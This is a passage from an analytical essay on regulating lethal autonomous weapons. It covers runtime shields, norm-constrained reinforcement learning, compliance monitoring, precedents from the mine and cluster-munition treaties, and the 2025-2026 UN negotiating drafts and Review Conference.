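A runtime shield is a filter for a controller of this kind. It holds a model of the situation and a list of the actions that are safe in each state. If the controller selects an action that isn't on the list, the shield blocks it or substitutes a safe one. In the model of the road, working backwards from "civilian vehicle struck" produced such a list. A shield with that list would replace any command to fire at a bus with a command to wait, whatever the controller had learned.

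The engineer therefore has to get the model right but doesn't have to understand the controller. Like the governor, however, the shield acts on its sensor readings even when those readings are wrong.

### Learning within a limit

A designer can also build the constraint into the learning. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate the machine's mission from the norms it must respect. The mission is a reward to maximise, and a norm is a logical condition that every acceptable policy (a choice of one action for each state) must meet. No amount of reward can then compensate for breaking a norm, whereas it could if the designer only subtracted points for civilian deaths.

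The underlying logic treats an obligation as whatever holds when the agent acts optimally. The algorithm itself needs only the content of the obligation, in the form

P≥λ(Φ U Ψ),

which means that, with probability at least λ, Φ stays true until Ψ becomes true. For a weapon, this could be "with probability at least 0.9, no civilian is struck until the deployment ends". The norm is a state-based constraint with a tolerance for risk, and the algorithm turns it into a list of permitted actions for each state:

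1. Find any policy that meets the condition.
2. For each state s, calculate x(s), the probability of fulfilling "Φ until Ψ" from there under the current policy.
3. For each action a available in s, calculate Y(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′), where T(s, a, s′) is the chance that a leads from s to s′.
4. Discard the actions for which Y is below λ.
5. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.
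6. Repeat until no state's action changes.

Makarova and Abbas tested this method on two small abstract models, one with four states and one with six that represents a robot moving around a grid. On the four-state model, the method found the best permissible policy. On the grid, where the robot had to reach a certain square with a probability of at least 0.3, it stopped at a policy worth 26 points, although another permissible policy was worth 79. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees only a policy that no single change of action can improve.

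Sometimes picking a permitted action at random helped the algorithm escape such dead ends. In a harder task, the robot had to reach a goal and avoid a hazard with a probability of at least 0.85. With its best setting, the algorithm found the top policy in 42 of 100 runs.

The safety guarantee also seems to have a gap. According to the proof, step 4 keeps every new policy within the limit. But step 4 checks the probability of avoiding a civilian strike from the state whose action is changing, while the limit applies from the start of the mission. Suppose the limit requires a probability of at least 0.9, and there is a 5% chance of a civilian strike before the weapon reaches its second state. The current policy carries no risk from there on, so its overall probability of avoiding a strike is 0.95. In the second state, another action earns more reward and has a 0.92 chance of avoiding a strike.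 It passes the test because 0.92 is above 0.9, but the overall probability falls to 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, which breaks the limit.

A designer can avoid this by recalculating the probability from the start before accepting each change. In their experiments, Makarova and Abbas did check whether the final policy met the condition. Anyone who adapted the method for a weapon would have to make at least that check.

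For the results to carry over, the designer would also need reliable probabilities for what everyone else will do. The method treats these as fixed, which suits a grid with obstacles better than an enemy who adapts to the weapon. The algorithm also assumes that the machine always knows which state it is in. Makarova and Abbas leave uncertainty about the state to future work, but a weapon that can't see who is aboard a bus would ordinarily face it. Finally, the algorithm visits every state repeatedly, and a realistic battlefield has far more than six.

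### Checking compliance afterwards

After engineers build a rule into a machine, somebody has to check whether the machine follows it. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, study a monitor that sees only some of what machines do. If the rule is a prohibition, seeing the forbidden action once is enough to prove a breach, but proving compliance requires seeing every action. If the rule is an obligation, seeing the required action once proves compliance, but proving a breach requires a complete record of the machine's actions.

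A monitor can sometimes infer events it didn't observe. In one example, robots move between offices along corridors, only some of which have cameras, and no robot may enter an office that another occupies. One robot starts in office E. No camera records it leaving E, but one then records it leaving office A, so it must have gone from E to A, which was occupied. A second robot could have moved only to A or E, and both were occupied, so the second robot must have broken the rule, although the monitor can't tell which office it entered.

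Criado and Such simulated this with up to 250 robots. The table gives the share of violations that each method detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Direct sightings only | With reconstruction, action known | With reconstruction, action unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | A further 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | A further 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | A further 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | A further 4% |

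Reconstruction helps a good deal, but with few cameras most violations still go unnoticed. It also requires knowing every action the robot could have taken, and it works only if nothing else changed the surroundings. An investigator could apply the same reasoning to a weapon whose log has a ten-minute gap. If the weapon used one missile during the gap and only people on foot were within range, the investigator could infer that it fired at them, but only after ruling out a misfire or a vehicle that had since driven away.

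A log showing that the weapon selected a person is enough to prove a breach of the ban "never fire at a person". A guarded rule applies only under a certain condition, so an investigator also needs to know whether that condition held at the time. For example, a video of a missile launch doesn't show whether a civilian was behind a wall within the blast radius.

Breaking a state-based rule leaves evidence that outsiders can find without the army's help, since graves and ruined houses remain long after the shot. But outsiders also have to show that a particular weapon caused the damage, and finding no bodies doesn't prove that nobody died.

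Many of the rules in Article 57 require an action, such as checking a target before attacking it. An army can use one record to prove that it checked, but an investigator needs a complete log to prove that nobody did. Designers can make gaps in the log easier to spot by numbering every shot, so that anyone can compare the total with the ammunition used.

The log should also keep the original sensor images. A governor might record that the target was a military convoy and that no hospital was nearby, but this shows only what the software concluded. If the sensors missed the hospital, the record will look the same as after a lawful strike, and only the images could reveal the mistake.

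## How do weapons treaties combine bans and conditions?

Before states discussed autonomous weapons, they had tried both a conditional rule and a blanket ban for a much simpler weapon, the anti-personnel mine. A mine explodes without anyone choosing the victim, so the drafters of those rules faced the same problem as with the weapon on the road.

### Mines

A protocol to the CCW, amended in 1996, lets armies lay long-lasting anti-personnel mines only in a marked, monitored and fenced area. They must clear the area before they leave, unless they hand it to another state's forces who accept responsibility for it. Anti-personnel mines used elsewhere must destroy themselves. At most 10% may fail to do so within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

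If an army lays 10,000 self-destructing mines, up to 1,000 could still be dangerous after a month and up to ten after four months. Because the rule caps only the share of mines that stay live, an army that lays a million could leave 1,000 live after four months and still comply. A cap on the risk of each strike has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit the number of strikes.

The protocol excuses an army from its duties in a fenced minefield if enemy action forces it out of the area and it can no longer perform those duties. But the protection can then lapse just when farmers need it, because they may well return to their fields once the front has moved on.

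The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Its parties undertake never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer them under any circumstances. A soldier can obey this ban without knowing who will walk past. The ban does not remove mines already in the ground, so the convention also requires each country to clear its mined areas, normally within ten years. Until then, the country must mark, monitor and fence them to keep civilians out. These duties concern the state of the world, and the fencing duty is worded much like the one in the 1996 protocol.

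The convention also closed a gap in the protocol's definition by dropping the word "primarily". The protocol covers mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person is present, near or in contact with them, so a manufacturer could claim that a mine has some other main purpose. The convention still exempts anti-vehicle mines fitted with a device that sets them off if someone tries to move them, even though the explosion may kill that person.

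The ban's effect is hard to judge from casualty figures. The Landmine Monitor, an annual count by campaign groups, recorded roughly 9,000 deaths and injuries in 1999, fewer than 4,000 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Most of the victims whose status was known were civilians. The fall is consistent with the ban having saved many people, but clearance teams were also removing old mines and some wars had ended. The later rise came largely with new wars, and with improvised mines laid by armed groups that are not parties to any treaty. The count also includes people hurt by other unexploded munitions, and it omits unreported victims.

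Even a perfect count of casualties couldn't show whether conditions or a ban protect people better, because the amended protocol, which sets conditions on mines, and the convention, which bans them, came into force within three months of each other. The two treaties also bind different sets of states. The United States, Russia, China and India accepted the conditions but never joined the ban. About 160 states have joined the ban, and many of them had little military use for mines.

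Some states that saw a use for anti-personnel mines have now left the Mine Ban Convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it was suspending its obligations. The convention does not provide for suspension, and a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Its drafters evidently expected governments to be most tempted to leave while they were fighting.

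If a ban applies in all circumstances, a government that wants to use the weapon against a new threat has to leave the treaty. The five states that left the mine ban are still parties to the 1996 protocol, so they have to fence their mines or use ones that self-destruct. Civilians have less protection than they did under the ban, but more than they would if the ban had been the only treaty.

### Cluster munitions and blinding lasers

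A cluster munition scatters smaller bombs over a wide area, and some of these often fail to explode until somebody picks them up or steps on them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans such weapons in the same "never under any circumstances" form as the mine convention. But its definition leaves out a munition that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
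- Each of them weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check most of these conditions by examining the weapon, without knowing where an army will fire it. The conditions are easy to check, but they only roughly match their purpose, which is to prevent indiscriminate effects and unexploded bombs. The convention bans a shell with ten submunitions even if all of them work perfectly. A shell with nine may be exempt, although a gunner could still fire it into a crowded market, where only the general law on attacks would protect people.

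Under the third condition, the cluster convention exempts some weapons partly because they find their own targets, even though this feature worries states in the CCW talks. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, which detect a target and strike it after release, among the autonomous weapons already in use. The exemption makes sense if the alternative is a bomblet that explodes wherever it lands, but the same feature may make things worse if it replaces a soldier who looks before firing.

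The ICRC also cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a ban that states agreed to before armies had widely used the weapon. It forbids lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not blinding that happens incidentally when an army lawfully uses a laser for another purpose, such as finding the range to a tank. Like the rule that protects the mechanic beside the tank, the ban depends on the purpose of the weapon or the attack, so it can treat two identical injuries differently.

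### The December 2025 draft

The draft that the GGE on LAWS reached in December 2025 combines all three forms. The table classifies its main provisions.

| Provision | Form | What someone has to know or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Never use systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL | Action-based | Whether any lawful use of the system is possible |
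| Never use a system if its effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires in the circumstances | Guarded | What the system will do in this setting |
| Never make civilians or civilian objects the object of attack | Action-based | Who is a civilian, and what the attack is directed at |
| Do not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot comply with IHL, except a few for training and countermeasures | Action-based, with an exception | Whether any lawful use of the system is possible |
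| Ensure that users can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting targets, duration, area and number of engagements | State-based, with limits on use as the means | What the effects will be, and which limits are tight enough |
| Ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human | State-based, about the weapon | How the software behaves, including any learning in the field |
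| Operate only within a defined perimeter and against military objects | Guarded | Where the weapon is, and what counts as a military object |

The first ban may cover very few weapons, because a manufacturer can nearly always describe a setting, such as an empty desert, where using the weapon would be lawful. The ban on attacking civilians repeats *Additional Protocol I*, so it leaves open the same question of what an autonomous weapon is "directed at".

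The second provision has no list of forbidden weapons, and the same weapon may be allowed on one road and prohibited on the next. An officer who can't tell whether civilian buses will set off the weapon may not use it there, even if no bus ever comes. Because the condition depends on what he can predict and limit, it is stricter than a rule about what actually happens. But the provision includes the words "as required by IHL", so he has to consult existing law to find out how much he must predict.

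The limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements have no figures. The group's 2023 report had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). One officer could set a limit of two hours and another two months, and both would have limited the duration. The mine protocol's 30 and 120 days are much easier to check. But a two-hour limit that suits a busy road would be pointlessly short for a torpedo system in empty waters, and no figure would suit both. The draft handles this by tying the limits to their aim, so a two-month limit on the busy road would fail because nobody could anticipate the effects for that long.

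These limits also have less force than the prohibitions. The draft prohibits attacks on civilians but says only that states "should" ensure control through the listed measures. A later paragraph says that people "must" take the prohibitions and measures into account in design, development and use, which is a weaker requirement than carrying the measures out.

### What changed before September

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three more drafts, dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, before the final report. Many of the changes concerned the duties to make a weapon predictable before anyone uses it.

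The December draft did not require the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but by June the text did. The July draft kept this requirement, which the ICRC called essential for meaningful human control, but no longer contained the restriction to military targets. Human Rights Watch reports that the references to all four qualities had also been removed by the time states adopted the report in September.

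Delegates had disagreed about what these words meant. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told them on 3 September that some states did not consider the terms agreed in humanitarian law, and that he had added explanations. A speaker in another United Nations transcript found it a challenge that the terms had separate technical meanings, but thought a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. When presenting the adopted report, the chair described a different requirement, that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This requirement is weaker in one respect, because a weapon can be understood without being reliable. Testers might understand very well, for example, that a weapon mistakes one bus in 20 for a troop transport.

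On 3 September, the chair removed the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer, leaving the matter to possible later negotiations. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, but that "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that weapons would be transferred and end up in other hands.

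The Ottawa Convention bars parties from keeping a store of mines for an emergency, so a frightened commander has none to lay. A rule that covered only use would leave the mines in the depot and rely on the commander's restraint to protect civilians. Removing the references to design and development narrowed the September text in the same way.

According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text also no longer mentions ethical considerations, and it refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. The chair's summary refers to compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be read more broadly. On either wording, the text would be of little help to someone whom police attack with such a weapon in peacetime. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on targets, duration, area and number among the losses. But Nicole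 van Rooijen, who runs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours.

One change may have made the text broader. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record before the adoption that the group understood the words "is capable of" to govern its definition of an autonomous weapon, and that it had considered and rejected proposals based on what a system was designed for or mainly does. A state therefore can't take a missile out of the definition by calling its autonomous mode a secondary feature. The negotiators of the Ottawa Convention had dealt with the same loophole by removing the word "primarily".

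The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group picked out by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular enemy formation. An officer who identifies one convoy and sends missiles that divide its lorries among themselves has chosen a specific group. But if he switches on a weapon for "large military vehicles on this road", he has chosen only a category, and the definition still covers the weapon. This distinction is relevant to how broadly the officer may describe his target, although the chair offered it to settle which weapons the text covers, not which attacks are lawful.

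At the same session, Türkiye limited what it was agreeing to. Its delegate said that the word "must" in the text only reflects duties a state already has, and noted that Türkiye is not a party to *Additional Protocol I*. She added that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. A state that reads the text this way could accept every paragraph without changing its conduct.

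### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC urged states to keep the July draft as a baseline, but wanted any binding treaty to contain two further rules. The first would prohibit "in all circumstances" the development or use of weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of people, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks.

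The first rule takes its list of triggers from the Ottawa Convention but covers more weapons. It applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army would also break it by deploying an anti-vehicle weapon where it knows people will set it off. The addition about target profiles probably also covers a weapon that targets rifles or a particular person's phone, though a manufacturer could argue that a phone doesn't "represent" anyone. A motorcycle is a harder case because its heat and outline include the rider's.

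As a way of protecting civilians, this rule forbids too much and too little in the same cases as "never fire at a person". It spares enemy infantry at a front that civilians have left, and it lets the weapon strike the returning bus. But the ICRC has wider purposes. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also fears that police forces would use them in peacetime, when human rights law permits force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The UN human rights office has given a similar warning about armed groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Those purposes are reasons to keep the weapon out of the world altogether, even though this also spares the infantry at the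 empty front. The ban would then have to cover manufacture and transfer, since criminals will not obey a rule about use. The ICRC's wording covers development, but the chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer.

The restriction to military objectives by nature is the treaty version of the rule "fire at tanks, never at buses". It is over-inclusive because it also forbids lawful strikes on a bus full of troops, a pick-up truck with a mounted machine gun, and a house the enemy uses as a headquarters. It would constrain armies fighting guerrillas much more than armies fighting tank divisions, because guerrillas own few things that are military by nature.

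The restriction can also be too permissive. A tank remains a military objective by nature even when children are playing beside it. The rule also depends on what the target is, while the weapon acts on what its sensors report. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that deciding mobile rocket launchers are military by nature doesn't establish whether the object a sensor has just found is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

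The ICRC says earlier drafts already contained this restriction and cites the December draft, but that draft said "military objects". The difference could be large, because a state might call a commandeered bus a military object while it carries troops.

Together, the two additions would allow the weapon on the road to strike only the tank. The first protects people on foot, and the second protects people in ordinary vehicles and buildings. Neither protects someone standing next to the tank. To protect bystanders like this, the ICRC relies on its other proposed limits, especially a rule that armies use autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

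### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions or prohibitions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully, that the weapons have big advantages in reducing harm, and that each state should decide how humans control them. The United States also opposes new binding rules and argues that existing law is sufficient, and Israel has long taken a similar position. The United States holds that people remain responsible for their decisions when they use a weapon with autonomous functions, because the machine isn't a moral agent that comes between them and the result.

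Schmitt, the Naval War College professor, and Jeffrey Thurnher, another American military lawyer, argued in 2013 that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. Like Wood, they argued that whether a weapon with poor recognition is lawful depends on where an army uses it. They accepted that particular systems or uses could be illegal, but argued that the existing rules on weapons and attacks would already forbid those, and that a ban on the whole class would also remove weapons that might spare lives.

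The December draft partly supports this case, because its firmest prohibitions forbid what the law already forbids. A treaty that only repeated existing law would add little for a state already bound by it. The ICRC sees the same problem but draws the opposite conclusion. It wants its two additions so that the text "does not merely restate the provisions of IHL".

The history of mines is evidence against the claim that general rules are enough. Attacking civilians and using weapons indiscriminately were already unlawful when armies were scattering mines in the decades before 1996. States still decided that they needed detailed conditions, and most of them then decided that even those were not enough. General rules leave commanders to interpret them for each new weapon, and commanders may do so in their own favour.

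But mines stay dangerous for longer than most autonomous weapons. A mine without a self-destruct mechanism remains a threat for decades, and no army can guard the fence around a minefield for that long. A loitering weapon that runs out of fuel after two hours needs a guard for only two hours. Conditions that failed for mines may therefore work for some autonomous weapons, provided that armies keep the deployments short. They are less likely to work for a sentry gun with mains power and no time limit, which is more like a mine.

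Lawyers disagree about what existing law requires, although the claim that it is enough also assumes they agree. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that this object is the one the weapon will hit. A commander can decide in advance that enemy radars are lawful targets. But if the weapon chooses its own target, the last step can only happen after activation, so the machine has to perform it.

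Sari's example is Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives on radars. People decide beforehand which radar signals belong to hostile air defences and how closely a detected signal must match them. The weapon then finds a signal, compares it with its library and attacks if it matches, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Sari thinks this division of labour can satisfy the law. The ICRC demands that humans make every legal determination before activation. Sari objects that no autonomous weapon could meet this demand, yet the ICRC proposes to ban only some of them.

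The ICRC could reply that a commander may judge a limited set of possible strikes in advance without having seen each target, and that its limits on targets, area and time are meant to allow this. Sari is right that this leaves the machine to confirm what it has found. They disagree on whether the machine is then making a legal determination or only carrying one out, and Article 57 does not settle this.

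The disagreement affected how states might read their own text. The June draft called for a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a human must answer for the assessment, or that a human must personally carry out every part of it. Sari defends the first reading. The second would rule out far more weapons. The September text uses the phrase "control and human judgment", in that order. Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

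Sari would rather states left the concept of human judgement undefined than adopted a bad definition. He suggests three ways to deal with duties that arise after activation. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which slows it down. It can make the judgement itself, which he says current systems can't do for proportionality. Or it can break off any attack that would require a judgement it can't make. The last option is a guarded rule, and its drawback is that the weapon would have to spare the tank whenever the blast might damage a farmhouse, even an empty one.

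### National rules

Reuters reports that the United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules. The American guideline is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Sari (2026) still cites the 2023 version in the longer paper behind his article.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Several kinds are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships by intercepting sudden attacks, as long as they select only objects as targets.

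A weapon that selects people therefore needs higher-level approval, but the directive doesn't require officials to refuse it. Like the casualty threshold in strike planning, the rule determines who decides. This suits a government that can't foresee which weapons it will want, and a careful reviewer might well reject a weapon that a treaty would allow. But the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, the department can change the directive without consulting any other state, and foreign civilians cannot enforce it.

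The directive is also broader than the UN text because it covers design, development, acquisition, testing and fielding as well as use, according to its opening provisions, reproduced by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The United States thus regulates its own engineers at stages that the September text no longer mentions, after changes that it and other states insisted on. It plausibly objects to other states having a say in rules at those stages, since it can't consider such rules unworkable when it applies them itself.

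### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, and 70 of them were among the CCW's 128 parties. The CCW works by consensus, so this majority could not open negotiations on its own. At the Review Conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, but the proposal failed, as the Associated Press reported in NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Campaigners blamed the major military powers, including Russia and the United States, for resisting stronger language.

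States did agree on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, and they left the experts to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she also acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

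The mandate goes further than the previous one, which only let the experts formulate "elements" of an instrument. But the states that blocked negotiations in November can also block a binding protocol in 2028, or agree to one only after removing any language that would constrain them. They removed much of this language from the September report within a week.

Supporters of a ban faced the same obstacle with mines. After the CCW produced only conditions on mine use in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside it, and they completed the Ottawa Convention the following year. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could include both of the ICRC's additions, because opponents could not veto them. It would probably not bind the United States or Russia, at least at first, and the other parties would have to decide whether a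 strict rule would still protect more people than a loose one that those two countries accepted.
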